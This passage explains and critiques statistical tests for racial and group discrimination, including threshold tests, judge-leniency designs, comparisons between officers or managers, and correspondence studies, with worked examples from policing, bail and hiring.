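The original model can take hours to fit, because calculations with beta distributions are slow. Pierson and colleagues replaced them with what they call *discriminant distributions*, which are also easier to interpret. In hiring terms, suppose a share φ of a group's applicants would do the job well. Each applicant gives the employer a signal x, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is δ for applicants who would do well and 0 for those who would not. The applicant's qualification is then

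Q = 1 / (1 + ((1 − φ) / φ) × exp(−δx + δ²/2))

Unlike φ, which describes the applicants, δ measures how easily the employer can tell good applicants from bad ones. If half the applicants would do well and the threshold is 50 percent, the employer hires half the applicants whatever δ is. But 69 percent of those hires succeed when δ is 1, and 84 percent when δ is 2.

The new version of the test cut the fitting time for frisks in New York from nearly two hours to under a minute. Speed matters because a careful auditor runs the test dozens of times to check it. Pierson and colleagues ran it almost 100 times for their paper, which would have taken about two months of continuous computing with the old version.

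The data covered 2.7 million pedestrian stops in New York between 2008 and 2012. Within the same precinct, the estimated thresholds for frisking black and Hispanic pedestrians were consistently lower than for white pedestrians. The earlier doubts about whether officers followed a threshold when frisking people apply here too.

Pierson and colleagues also extended the test to the decision to stop someone, although nobody records the people officers don't stop. They assumed that officers were equally likely to meet anyone in a precinct and took its racial mix from the census. For about 723,000 stops on suspicion of carrying a weapon, the estimated threshold was around 6 percent for white pedestrians, 2 percent for Hispanic pedestrians and 1 percent for black pedestrians. Halving or doubling the assumed white share of the people officers met barely changed these estimates, partly because it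 did not affect the hit rates, which were much higher for white pedestrians.

Researchers have since used the fast version on traffic searches by eight state patrols and six city police departments. In the cities, the average threshold was 10 percent for white drivers and about 5 percent for black and Hispanic drivers. For the state patrols, it was 21 percent for white drivers, 16 percent for black drivers and 14 percent for Hispanic drivers.

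### How much depends on the assumed shape

Sharad Goel helped design both versions of the threshold test and later co-wrote its most direct criticism. Gaebler and Goel call the approach "sensitive to the exact model form" and add that the data alone do not identify the estimates.

The North Carolina figures show why. Suppose officers thought that 3.1 percent of white drivers each had a 32 percent chance of carrying contraband and that everyone else had almost no chance. The search rate and hit rate would match the real ones, and the threshold could be anywhere up to 32 percent. The model estimates 15 percent because it assumes a smooth beta distribution, which places some drivers just above the threshold. How many it places there depends on the curve's shape, and officers never learned whether the 97 percent of white drivers they didn't search had contraband.

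The designers reply that reasonable changes to the assumptions make little difference. Simoiu and colleagues got the same main results with broader priors. In New York, the thresholds from the beta and discriminant versions had a correlation of 0.95. But Pierson and colleagues chose discriminant distributions partly because they can approximate beta distributions, so the comparison is between two rather similar shapes. Both versions also assume that race and department contribute separately. A more demanding check would let the racial difference in spread vary between departments, though the auditor would then need other assumptions to make up for the extra unknowns.

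*Testing for Racial Bias in Police Traffic Searches* (Shea, 2023), by an economist outside the group, lists the threshold test among methods that need such restrictions and proposes a method that does not assume a specific shape. Shea's method examines one officer at a time and relies on the mix of drivers the officer meets changing with the hour. It assumes that the officer's willingness to search a driver of a given risk does not change with the hour. It then finds every pattern of willingness that could have produced the officer's record, and indicates bias only if no single pattern could explain the searches of both white and minority drivers.

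However, the method is often inconclusive and gives ranges instead of single estimates. Shea applied it to the 50 Nashville officers with the most searches, who averaged more than 250 searches of each group. Six failed the test at the 5 percent level, compared with the two or three failures that chance alone could produce among 50 unbiased officers.

### Linking daylight and darkness

Another way to make up for missing information is to observe the same people under two conditions. After dark, officers find it harder to see someone's race before deciding to stop them, so researchers have run the threshold test separately on daylight and darkness stops to see whether the racial gap shrinks. Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, found a flaw in this approach when they tried it on New York's stops. They used only stops from the hours around dusk, when the people on the street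 should be much the same in daylight and darkness, but the estimated risk distributions for the same racial group still differed sharply between the two.

Their version gives each group a single distribution for both daylight and darkness and lets only the threshold change. It also requires every group's threshold to be no higher in darkness than in daylight. On 146,491 New York stops, its overall results were the same as the original test's, with lower thresholds for minority pedestrians, and it flagged some additional disparities.

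Yuan and Ye also compared the two methods on simulated data from 50 precincts with known thresholds. The new test detected more of the biased precincts but estimated the thresholds less accurately. Yuan and Ye attribute the older test's greater accuracy to overfitting, which means fitting random quirks in the data too closely. This explanation is hard to accept because overfitting normally makes estimates less accurate. The simulation also favoured the new test because the simulated data met its assumptions. Every simulated precinct had a real racial gap, so the simulation could not show how often the test would wrongly flag a precinct that treated everyone alike.

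Sharing one distribution seems a clear improvement, but the rule about thresholds is harder to defend. Suppose officers stop white pedestrians at a 6 percent risk and black pedestrians at 1 percent in daylight. If they can't see race at night, they might stop everyone at 3 percent. The threshold for black pedestrians would rise after dark, which the model forbids. Yuan and Ye offer a proof that lower thresholds at night must also be closer together, but this is false, because thresholds of 50 and 40 percent could fall to 45 and 10 percent, widening the gap from 10 to 35 percentage points.

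### Using the test on an employer

Simoiu and colleagues suggest hiring as a possible use of the threshold test. The auditor would need the number of applicants, hires and successful hires for each group, broken down by office or job family. Comparing four ethnic groups across 20 offices would give 160 observed rates and 126 unknowns. Comparing only men and women would give 80 rates and 82 unknowns, and the answer would depend partly on the priors. Splitting men and women by ethnicity would provide more groups, but with fewer hires in each.

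The number of hires will probably be the main obstacle. The North Carolina departments each made an average of about 460 searches per racial group. To match that in 20 offices with four groups each, the company would need nearly 37,000 hires. With ten hires from a group in an office, the standard error of a 60 percent success rate is 15 points, so the estimate for that office would come mostly from the company-wide average.

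The difference between the groups' applicants should also be about the same in every office. This may well be true of a bank whose branches all hire tellers. It is less plausible across the jobs at a single head office that hires engineers, lawyers and receptionists. The model would also fail if some branches knew one group's schools and former employers much better than other branches did, since the difference in spread between the groups would then vary from branch to branch.

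Changes in the number of vacancies can cause the same problem as night-time searches. A branch with many openings may accept people it would reject in a month with few. If one group applies mostly in months with few openings, it faces a higher average threshold, even though the branch treats everyone who applies in the same month alike. The auditor can check for this by running the test separately for months with many openings and months with few, if each set has enough hires.

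If an employer has started to hide names on applications, an auditor could compare hiring decisions before and after the change, similar to the comparison between daylight and darkness. Provided the new policy did not change who applied or what else recruiters could see, the auditor could assume that each group's qualification distribution stayed the same and estimate how the thresholds changed.

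Before trusting any of these estimates, the auditor should simulate records for a company of the same size in which every group faces the same threshold but some groups vary more than others. If the test shows a double standard in the simulated records, it could also show a false one in the real records.

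## Testing with decision makers of different leniency

Two recruiters reviewing similar applications will usually hire different numbers of people. The applicants whom only the more lenient recruiter would hire are close to the hiring threshold. An auditor who can isolate these applicants can compare marginal outcomes without scores, detailed files or assumptions about how qualification is distributed. Economists have used this method, called a *leniency design*, mostly to study judges, and the results have led to a dispute about whether marginal outcomes reveal bias at all.

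### Two recruiters

Suppose a company assigns applications at random to a lenient recruiter and a strict one. Each recruiter receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B.

| | Hires | Successful hires | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, lenient recruiter | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| Group A, strict recruiter | 300 | 228 | 76% |
| Group A, difference | 100 | 52 | 52% |
| Group B, lenient recruiter | 300 | 210 | 70% |
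| Group B, strict recruiter | 200 | 148 | 74% |
| Group B, difference | 100 | 62 | 62% |

The two piles were alike, so the lenient recruiter's 100 additional hires from group A must account for the 52 additional successes. With h for the hiring rate, s for the success rate, and L and S for the lenient and strict recruiters,

success rate of the extra hires = (h_L × s_L − h_S × s_S) / (h_L − h_S)

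The lenient recruiter's hires succeed 70 percent of the time in both groups, so the ordinary outcome test detects no discrimination. The strict recruiter's results weakly suggest a higher standard for A. The robust outcome test is inconclusive for both recruiters, because B has a lower selection rate but not a higher success rate under either one. But the lenient recruiter's additional hires from B succeed ten percentage points more often than those from A, which suggests that B faced the stricter standard.

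A gap in success rates between the extra hires from each group doesn't prove a double standard, though. Suppose the lenient recruiter hires everyone with at least a 50 percent chance of success and the strict one everyone with at least 65 percent, whichever group they come from. The extra hires are then the people between 50 and 65 percent. If those from A are mostly near the bottom of that range and those from B near the top, their success rates could be 52 and 62 percent without any double standard. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, point out that infra-marginality returns whenever decision makers' leniency differs by a discrete amount.

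The remedy is to have many recruiters. If two of them have thresholds one point apart, the people between those thresholds can differ by at most one point. With enough recruiters, the auditor can plot successful hires per applicant against the hiring rate and draw a smooth curve. The curve's slope at any hiring rate is the success rate of the marginal hires at that rate.

The method also needs many applicants, because it divides a small difference in successes by a small difference in hires. With the numbers in the table, the ten-point gap has a standard error of about 16 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true ten-point gap, the auditor would need about 21,000 applicants from each group for each recruiter.

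### What the comparison assumes

Random assignment matters so much because the calculation magnifies small errors. If the lenient recruiter happened to get slightly better applicants from group B, and ten more of the hires succeeded as a result, the estimate for B would rise from 62 to 72 percent. The same would happen if the lenient recruiter also trained the new hires well. So the recruiter must affect an applicant's outcome only by deciding whether to hire.

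The lenient recruiter must also be willing to hire everyone the strict one would hire, a condition economists call *monotonicity*. Suppose instead that the recruiters disagree about whom to hire from group A. Out of every 100 applicants, both would hire the same 25, only the lenient one would hire another 15, and only the strict one would hire a different 5. If 60 percent of the 15 and 76 percent of the 5 would succeed, the calculation gives

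(15 × 0.60 − 5 × 0.76) / (15 − 5) = 0.52

This matches the table exactly, but 52 percent is not the success rate of either recruiter's exclusive hires. Recruiters with different tastes or different skill at reading a CV could easily disagree in this way.

The condition must hold within each group, but the same recruiter need not be more lenient towards both, so an auditor can rank the recruiters separately for A and for B. The auditor can also check whether recruiters who are lenient overall are lenient towards each kind of applicant, such as graduates and non-graduates. Failing this check would count against the design, but recruiters could pass it and still disagree about individuals.

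### Bail judges in Miami and Philadelphia

Courts often assign cases to judges by rota, which is close to random assignment. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, used this to study how judges in Miami and Philadelphia decided whom to release before trial. Judges are supposed to release most defendants while limiting the risk that they will commit new crimes or miss court. If judges hold black defendants to a stricter standard, the black defendants they only just release should be rearrested less often than the white defendants they only just release.

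The researchers measured each judge's leniency from their other cases that year, separately for black and white defendants. They then estimated how much rearrests rose when defendants of each race came before more lenient judges. The results changed somewhat between drafts. The latest figures, from the study's *Online Appendix* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang 2020), cover 256,253 cases.

| | Gap in rearrest at the margin, white minus black | Standard error |
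|---|---|---|
| Both cities | 22 points | 10 |
| Miami | 26 points | 12 |
| Philadelphia | 5 points | 18 |

Marginal white defendants were thus far more likely to be rearrested before their cases ended, which suggests that judges required black defendants to be safer than white defendants before releasing them. A second method, which fits a smooth curve across judges, gave a pooled gap of 23 points.

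Simple averages would have suggested the opposite, bias against white defendants. In Miami, the police rearrested 28 to 29 percent of released black defendants and 20 to 21 percent of released white defendants. An ordinary regression on the data from both cities, adjusted for charges, criminal history and other recorded facts, still gives a gap of 0.7 points in that direction.

The size of the marginal gap is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 42 points for both cities together. Almost all the evidence comes from Miami, since the Philadelphia figures are compatible with no bias or with large bias in either direction.

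The design held up reasonably well. Judges who were more lenient overall released more defendants in each category checked, including people accused of felonies, violent crimes and drug offences, as monotonicity requires. The November 2017 draft of *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* calculates that the remaining jumps in leniency from one judge to the next could distort the gap by at most 1.1 points.

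The researchers argued that inaccurate stereotypes were a more likely cause than animosity. Black and white judges both appeared biased against black defendants, and the bias was smaller among full-time judges and experienced part-time ones. Miami's bail judges were trial judges who covered weekend shifts once or twice a year, so they had few chances to learn which defendants they could safely release. The researchers favoured the theory that people exaggerate real differences between groups. If black defendants are somewhat over-represented among the riskiest cases, a hurried judge may treat a typical black defendant as one of those cases. The researchers called this evidence suggestive, which seems right because the intervals are wide even before the judges are divided into subgroups.

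### Equally risky defendants in New York

A judge who accurately uses race to predict misconduct, and then applies the same threshold to everyone, passes a marginal outcome test. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) also captures this kind of discrimination by measuring how much more often judges release white defendants than black defendants who would behave in the same way if released.

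Nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved if released, but the researchers show that an auditor needs only one missing number for each race, the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct if released. In a hypothetical example, a judge receives 100 defendants of each race, and the auditor knows that 25 of the white defendants and 30 of the black defendants would commit misconduct.

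| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 70 | 60 |
| Released and commit misconduct | 14 | 12 |
| Release rate for those who would commit misconduct | 14 / 25 = 56% | 12 / 30 = 40% |
| Release rate for those who would not | 56 / 75 = 75% | 48 / 70 = 69% |

The judge favours white defendants by 16 points in the first category and 6 in the second. Weighting these by the number of defendants in each category gives an average gap of about 9 points, so differences in risk explain only about 1 point of the raw 10-point gap.

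To find the missing number, the researchers looked at the most lenient judges. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among released defendants would be the rate for all defendants. No judge does that, so the researchers extended the trend across judges. If misconduct among released defendants is 16 percent for judges who release 70 percent of defendants, 18 percent for those who release 80 percent and 20 percent for those who release 90 percent, extending a straight line through these points gives 22 percent at full release. This step requires random assignment but not monotonicity, so judges may disagree about who is dangerous. However, the answer depends on how the trend continues beyond the most lenient judge.

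In New York City, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than black defendants. Arnold and colleagues' most conservative estimate is that 4.2 points of this gap, or 62 percent, remained between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They found a disparity for 87 percent of judges, and it was larger among stricter judges and those who saw fewer black defendants. Controlling for criminal history, type of crime and other recorded traits would have lowered the estimate from 4.2 points to 3.5 because of the included-variable bias described earlier.

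Like any gap in error rates, this disparity can have several causes. To separate them, the researchers added a more restrictive model of how judges form and act on their predictions. In this model, the disparity came partly from racial bias at the margin and partly from statistical discrimination. Judges also seemed to have less precise information about black defendants, which narrowed the gap, because when judges release most people, imprecise information keeps a defendant's apparent risk close to the average and therefore below the cut-off.

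### When marginal outcomes mislead

Every leniency design aims to recover the outcomes of marginal candidates. Canay and colleagues argue that the conclusions an auditor could draw from even perfectly recovered outcomes depend on what else the decision maker cares about. They show that this problem extends well beyond the earlier example of an employer who wanted hires to stay as well as perform.

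They compare two models of a decision. Both descend from a 1951 model by the economist A. D. Roy, in which workers choose the occupation that pays them more. In hiring terms, a recruiter in the *extended Roy model* hires an applicant when

Q ≥ t(recruiter, group)

and a recruiter in the *generalized Roy model* does so when

Q ≥ t(recruiter, group, v)

where v is anything else the recruiter knows about the applicant that the auditor doesn't. Under the first rule, all members of a group face the same threshold, so the success rate of the marginal ones equals that threshold. Under the second, the threshold varies within a group, and the marginal members of A and B may be quite different kinds of people.

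A hypothetical shop needs staff in the evenings. Its recruiter accepts a lower chance of success from applicants who can work more evenings, and applies the same rule to both groups. Availability is equally common in the two groups, but it predicts success differently in each.

| Evenings available | Threshold for everyone | Chance of success, group A | Chance of success, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
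| None | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| One | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| Two | 50% | 50% | 70% |

The marginal applicants from group A are those who can work two evenings, and 50 percent of them succeed. In group B, they are those who can work one evening, and 60 percent succeed. An auditor who knew both figures exactly would infer that group B faced a higher standard, although the recruiter never considered group membership.

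The auditor can even get the direction of bias wrong. Suppose the recruiter demands five points more from A at every level of availability, and A's two-evening applicants have a 55 percent chance of success. These applicants are again the marginal ones, and their success rate is still below the 60 percent for B. The auditor would infer discrimination against B even though the recruiter was discriminating against A.

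Random assignment and monotonicity help an auditor find the marginal candidates, but they don't help interpret those candidates' outcomes. The problem remains even though availability has the same distribution in both groups. This is probably the most surprising part of the critique, because researchers usually worry about hidden factors that are correlated with race.

The test works only if the decision maker's threshold doesn't depend on anything the auditor can't observe. A bail judge could violate this condition by worrying that a defendant would lose a job if detained, by overestimating the danger posed by people with a serious current charge and little criminal history, or by having a racial bias that is stronger against defendants who speak in a certain way. Canay and colleagues think the condition is more plausible for loan officers, who have a well-measured goal and detailed data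 on earlier borrowers. In the shop example, the auditor could solve the problem by recording availability and comparing applicants with the same availability, provided each group had marginal applicants at that level.

Even under the extended model, researchers can infer only the threshold as a whole from marginal outcomes, not how much of it comes from preferences, mistakes or other aims.

### The argument over the definition of bias

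In *Comment on Canay, Mogstad, and Mountjoy (2020)*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2020), who conducted the Miami and Philadelphia study, object that the critique defines bias too narrowly. They describe a judge who is stricter with everyone from one postcode because 99 percent of the defendants who live there are black. If postcode is unrelated to risk, this is plainly racial discrimination. But the judge would count as unbiased under a definition that compares people with identical non-racial characteristics, because black and white defendants from the same postcode receive the same treatment. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang define bias as a difference between the thresholds that marginal defendants of each race faced, even if those defendants differ in other ways.

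They had not made this clear in the published article, and its formal definition did compare defendants with the same characteristics. They corrected the definition after reading the critique. Canay and colleagues accept that the new definition makes the test logically valid, but object that it would label a judge as biased even if the judge's rule did not involve race at all.

The shop's recruiter is such a case, and the example suggests that both sides have a point. Accepting a lower chance of success from people who can work evenings is reasonable if the shop is busy then. But if the hidden factor were whether an applicant lived in a mostly white neighbourhood, the same marginal outcomes could result from redlining. An auditor has to find out separately whether the employer had a good reason for considering the other factor.

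### What a marginal gap can still show

Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, offers a more modest interpretation that does not require the extended model. Suppose a judge has a single task, such as limiting misconduct, and does it by predicting risk accurately and applying one threshold to everyone. The judge may use any information, including race. Of the defendants this judge considers to have exactly a 30 percent risk, 30 percent in each racial group will commit misconduct. A marginal gap therefore proves that the judge was not deciding in this way.

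The gap could come from prejudice, a false stereotype, or a different aim such as protecting defendants' jobs, all of which Hull counts as departures from accurate statistical discrimination. The gap alone doesn't show which of these is responsible, but the pattern across hiring or release rates can narrow the possibilities. Someone who ranks applicants by accurate predictions of success hires the best first, so the marginal hires must get worse as the hiring rate rises. If the extra hires between a 20 and a 30 percent hiring rate succeed 55 percent of the time, and those between 30 and 40 percent succeed 63 percent of the time, accurate predictions of success cannot explain the ranking.

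| As the hiring rate rises, marginal hires | No gap between groups | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Get steadily worse | Consistent with accurate predictions and one threshold | Consistent with accurate predictions and different thresholds |
| Do not get steadily worse | Inaccurate predictions, or another aim | Inaccurate predictions, or another aim |

The upper row describes only what can be observed about the decisions. A recruiter with false beliefs can make the same choices as one with accurate beliefs and a prejudice. Canay and colleagues derived the same pattern as a test of the extended model, and they insist that a model can fit the data without being the right one.

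Hull's approach has an advantage when a decision maker overlooks something. Suppose a judge forgets to ask defendants about their families but otherwise predicts accurately and applies one threshold. If the auditor defines risk by everything the judge could have learned, the threshold seems to vary with the forgotten facts. The test is then uninformative under Canay and colleagues' analysis, whereas under Hull's it correctly finds no bias. But the bank that deliberately ignored credit histories would pass the test for the same reason, so excusing ignorance isn't always desirable.

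Decision makers can also pass the test while treating groups very unequally. Hull cites a study of traffic stops in Texas by Feigenberg and Miller, in which the typical state trooper in effect searched drivers at random but searched minority drivers more often. If officers choose at random, the marginal driver is as likely to carry contraband as the average one, so groups that carry contraband equally often have equal marginal outcomes however unequal their search rates are. A sign of random searching is that the hit rate stays flat as the search rate rises.

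Hull's interpretation is most useful where the law gives decision makers one narrow task, as it arguably does with bail. Employers may legitimately want many things from a hire, so few would be troubled by proof that a recruiter was doing something other than predicting job success, though such proof would be a reason to ask questions.

### Comparing officers of different races

Some tests compare groups of decision makers instead of individuals, and Anwar and Fang published one such test for police searches in 2006. Their test does not require the equilibrium between drivers and police that Knowles and colleagues assumed. Suppose white officers are generally quicker to search than black officers, but neither group considers the driver's race. White officers should then search a larger share of both white and black drivers than black officers do, and find contraband in a smaller share of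 their searches of each race. If the ranking of the two groups of officers changes with the driver's race, at least one group is treating drivers unequally.

Infra-marginality does not affect this comparison, because the white and black officers' records cover the same group of drivers. The distribution of risk among black drivers, whatever its shape, is the same for both sets of officers as long as they stop similar people. The comparison also requires that the officers' thresholds depend only on race, as in the extended Roy model.

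But the test detects only *relative* bias. Suppose officers apply these thresholds:

| | White drivers | Black drivers |
|---|---|---|
| White officers | 10% | 5% |
| Black officers | 15% | 8% |

All the officers search black drivers on weaker evidence than white drivers, but white officers have the lower threshold for both groups. The order of their search rates is therefore the same for both groups, and the test finds no discrimination. When the order does change, the auditor can't tell which officers are discriminating. Suppose white officers had a threshold of 10 percent for white drivers and 5 percent for black drivers, while black officers used 8 percent for everyone. White officers would then search fewer white drivers and more black drivers than black officers would. The same would happen if white officers used 9 percent for everyone and black officers used 8 percent for white drivers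 and 10 percent for black drivers.

Anwar and Fang found no evidence of relative bias, but noted that their test could not rule out bias that all officers shared. The same limitation applies to the Miami bail data. White judges were half a point more lenient towards both groups, releasing 55.7 percent of white defendants and 53.5 percent of black defendants, compared with 55.2 and 53.0 percent for black judges. The ranking of white and black judges by rearrest rate differed with the defendant's race, but by no more than chance could easily produce (p = 0.58). Arnold and colleagues therefore found no relative bias in the same records that gave a marginal gap of 26 points. Both results can be right if black and white judges held black defendants to a similarly strict standard.

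### Managers who hire salespeople

Benson, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn apply the same idea to hiring in retail stores. They compare the sales of workers hired by managers of their own race with the sales of workers hired by managers of other races, using both the mean and the variance. The variance helps distinguish between possible reasons why managers may hire fewer applicants from another group. Managers may prefer their own group, they may be worse at judging applicants from the other group, or workers may sell more under a manager of the same race.

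In a hypothetical store, applicants' potential sales follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A manager from the applicants' own group has information that explains half of the variance and hires anyone with expected sales of at least 0.5. The other rows show how the same applicants would fare with a manager from another group, under three explanations chosen to give the same hiring rate.

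| Manager | Share hired | Mean sales of hires | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same group | 24% | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Other group, demands expected sales of 0.71 | 16% | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| Other group, information explains only a quarter of the variance | 16% | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Other group, each worker sells 0.21 less | 16% | 0.87 | 0.77 |

An auditor could not distinguish the three explanations from hiring rates alone. If the manager has a higher threshold, their hires sell more on average than those of the same-group manager. Under the other two explanations, they sell less on average. Sales vary more among the hires of a manager who judges applicants poorly, while a uniform loss of sales leaves the spread almost unchanged.

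All four rows use the same applicants, so the differences cannot come from one group of applicants being better or more varied than another. In a real store, the auditor would have to check that managers of different races chose from similar applicants, for instance by comparing managers who had worked at the same branch. Sales can also mislead if managers favour workers of their own race when assigning customers or shifts.

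Like the police test, this comparison cannot detect bias that all decision makers share. If every manager in the company held black applicants to the same higher threshold, black workers hired by black managers and by white managers would have similar sales.

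## Testing with matched fictitious applications

Every test that uses real applicants faces the problem that the groups may differ. Researchers can avoid this by inventing the applicants. In a *correspondence study*, they send employers fictitious applications that are alike except for a name or another detail signalling a group, then count the replies. The method seems to escape infra-marginality altogether, because the researchers make the groups equally strong and don't need to know how the hires turned out. It can also detect bias that every recruiter shares, which comparisons between recruiters cannot.

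Correspondence studies grew out of *audit studies*, which send matched pairs of people to apply in person. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, reviewed three of them. In Washington, only the white tester got the job in 46 of 241 attempts, and only the black tester in 14. The counts were 19 and 9 of 197 in Chicago, and 7 and 12 of 145 in Denver. Heckman stressed that employers had treated the two testers alike in 75 to 87 percent of attempts, and saw little evidence of pervasive discrimination. But in most of those attempts neither tester got the job, which gives little evidence of whom the employer preferred. The gap in Washington is also hard to dismiss, since white testers got the job 36 percent of the time and black testers 22 percent.

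Even carefully matched testers can differ in manner. Some had also heard about pervasive discrimination during their training, and may have behaved accordingly. Written applications from fictitious people avoid both problems. In the best-known American correspondence study, by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004), employers replied to 9.7 percent of applications with white-sounding names. The reply rate was about a third lower for applications with black-sounding names.

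### What the application leaves out

In 1993 Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised an objection that applies even to perfectly matched paper applications. Any application leaves out traits that matter for the job, such as reliability. Employers may believe that two groups are equal in these traits on average but that one group varies more. Even if they apply the same hiring threshold to both groups, they can then call back the groups at different rates.

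Let x be the value of what the application shows, t the threshold, and σ the standard deviation of the missing traits, which average zero in both groups. If those traits follow a normal distribution, then

callback rate = Φ((x − t) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. Heckman drew the case where σ is 1 in one group and 1.5 in the other. The table works it out for groups A and B, and its last column raises B's threshold by 0.25, as Heckman did in a second diagram.

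| Application compared with A's threshold | A, spread 1 | B, spread 1.5, same threshold | B, spread 1.5, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit short | 16% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.5 units short | 31% | 37% | 31% |
| At the threshold | 50% | 50% | 43% |
| 1 unit above | 84% | 75% | 69% |

A weak application succeeds only if the traits missing from it are unusually good, and a strong one fails only if they are unusually bad. Both are more common in the more varied group. So with equal thresholds, a researcher who sends weak applications finds discrimination against A, and one who sends strong applications finds discrimination against B. The percentages match those for the demanding and lenient employers in the earlier example with normal distributions, but here the researcher's choice of application determines the sign of the gap.

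The last column shows a more serious problem with the method. Employers hold B to a higher standard, yet a study with applications one unit short finds that they favour B, and one with applications half a unit short finds no difference. Heckman wrote that audits can find discrimination where there is none and can also hide it where it exists.

Every employer receives the same file and none observes the missing traits, so it isn't obvious why 16 percent should reply instead of all or none. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, suggests that employers may guess at the missing traits, with guesses that vary as much as the traits do, or that the traits may matter more at some firms than at others. If employers assumed each applicant had the group's average traits, equal averages would lead to equal treatment at every level of quality, and the objection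 would fail.

The same argument applies if employers care about an applicant's chance of meeting a fixed standard. With the weak application, that chance is 16 percent for A and 25 percent for B. An employer who interviews anyone with at least a 20 percent chance invites only the applicant from B. This employer is engaging in statistical discrimination because it uses group membership as evidence of qualification, but it applies the same threshold to both groups.

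### Separating the spread from the threshold

Neumark's correction requires applications of different quality. With A's spread set to 1, the two callback rates are

A: Φ(βx − t)

B: Φ((βx − t − d) / σ)

where β is the weight employers give to quality, d is the extra amount they demand of B, and σ is B's spread relative to A's. At a single level of quality, many combinations of d and σ fit the same two rates. But a wider spread also makes B's callback rate respond less to quality, so a second level of quality can separate them.

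B's relative spread and the extra amount employers demand of B can be recovered exactly from the first and last rows of the table, without observing the missing traits. A's rates of 16 and 84 percent correspond to −1 and +1 on the standard normal scale, a rise of 2. B's rates in the last column, 20 and 69 percent, correspond to −0.83 and +0.50, a rise of 1.33. Dividing 2 by 1.33 gives B's relative spread, 1.5. The midpoint of B's two values is −0.17, and multiplying it by 1.5 gives −0.25, so employers demand 0.25 more of B.

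Neumark's method depends on three assumptions: employers follow a threshold rule, the traits missing from the applications are normally distributed, and each visible qualification adds as much to an employer's estimate for B as for A. If the study varies several qualifications, the researcher can partly check the third. When the groups differ only in the spread of the missing traits, the effect of every qualification should be weaker for B by the same proportion. But the same pattern would appear if employers skimmed B's applications and so discounted everything in them by, say, a third. Neumark acknowledges this possibility but considers it unlikely when there are many qualifications. Inattentive reading seems a plausible cause, however many qualifications there are.

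Bertrand and Mullainathan sent both stronger and weaker applications, so their data suit the method. Stronger applications raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for black names. The researchers asked whether this smaller increase gave black workers less reason to acquire skills. In Neumark's model, the weaker response instead reflects a wider spread among black applicants, estimated at 1.26 to 1.37 times the spread among white applicants.

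With that correction, the estimated effect of a higher standard for black applicants rises from 3 percentage points to 7–9. The applications were weak enough that the wider spread helped black applicants, which hid part of the discrimination. The direction is more credible than the size. The standard errors are about 4 points, the data are also compatible with equal spreads, and a loss of 9 points is nearly as large as the whole white callback rate. The estimate is so large because the calculation extends the slope at an average application in a straight line.

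Neumark thought it hard to know whether a study's applications were weak or strong, since nobody can observe the pool of real applicants. In the model, however, only the distance from the threshold matters, and a callback rate below 50 percent means the application fell short of it. Most hiring studies have rates well below 50 percent, so if the model is right, unequal spreads in those studies favour the more varied group.

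### Thirteen estimates, corrected

Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to ten studies that had varied the quality of their applications. Six of the studies were about hiring, and all 13 of their estimates had originally shown discrimination. After correction, only six of the 13 still did. The table gives some examples, in percentage points.

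| Applicants | Original gap | Corrected gap (standard error) | Spread relative to majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern, Sweden | −9.5 | −10.2 (2.4) | 1.03 |
| Chinese, Canada | −5.3 | −13.1 (4.6) | 1.46 |
| Pakistani, Canada | −7.3 | −7.6 (7.8) | 0.97 |
| Turkish, Belgium | −8.2 | +4.4 (6.8) | 0.49 |
| Malay, Malaysia | −15.2 | +24.4 (10.8) | 0.11 |

The count of six out of 13 makes the original evidence look weaker than it is. Of the seven estimates that stopped showing discrimination, four changed sign and one shrank by about half. The other two were at least as large as before but were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The Pakistani estimate barely changed, but its standard error rose from 0.9 to 7.8 points.

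The Malaysian result is the most dramatic and the least believable. It implies that employers see only a ninth as much variation among Malay applicants as among Chinese ones and that, once the model accounts for this difference, they strongly favour Malays. It seems more likely that the model's assumptions fail. Neumark and Rich note that other results from that study do not fit their explanation neatly.

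The results of the four housing studies were much more robust, and every corrected estimate still showed discrimination. Neumark and Rich suggest that a landlord mainly wants to know whether a tenant can pay, and that a short message can convey this. An employer has to work with the applicant for years, so what the application omits matters more.

### Whether unequal spreads are an excuse

Neumark gives two reasons for removing the effect of the spread. To Neumark's knowledge, legal scholars have not treated decisions based on a group's variability as discrimination. The effect is also partly an artefact, because the applications researchers send cover a much narrower range of quality than real ones.

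Neumark and Rich's stronger claim, that there would be no bias if the fictitious applications had the same range of quality as real ones, seems too strong. Suppose real applications average one unit below the threshold, with a standard deviation of 1. Employers would then call back 24 percent of group A and 29 percent of group B. The gap would be 5 points instead of the 9 in the table, and it would disappear only if the average application were at the threshold.

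The legal reason is also open to question. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) argues that an employer who lets an applicant's perceived race influence a callback has engaged in disparate treatment, whatever the motive. By that standard, a difference in callbacks between otherwise identical applications is evidence of discrimination without any correction. The Heckman–Siegelman objection matters much less when an auditor wants to know whether those applications were treated differently than when the auditor wants to know whether the threshold differed.

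### Eighty-three thousand applications

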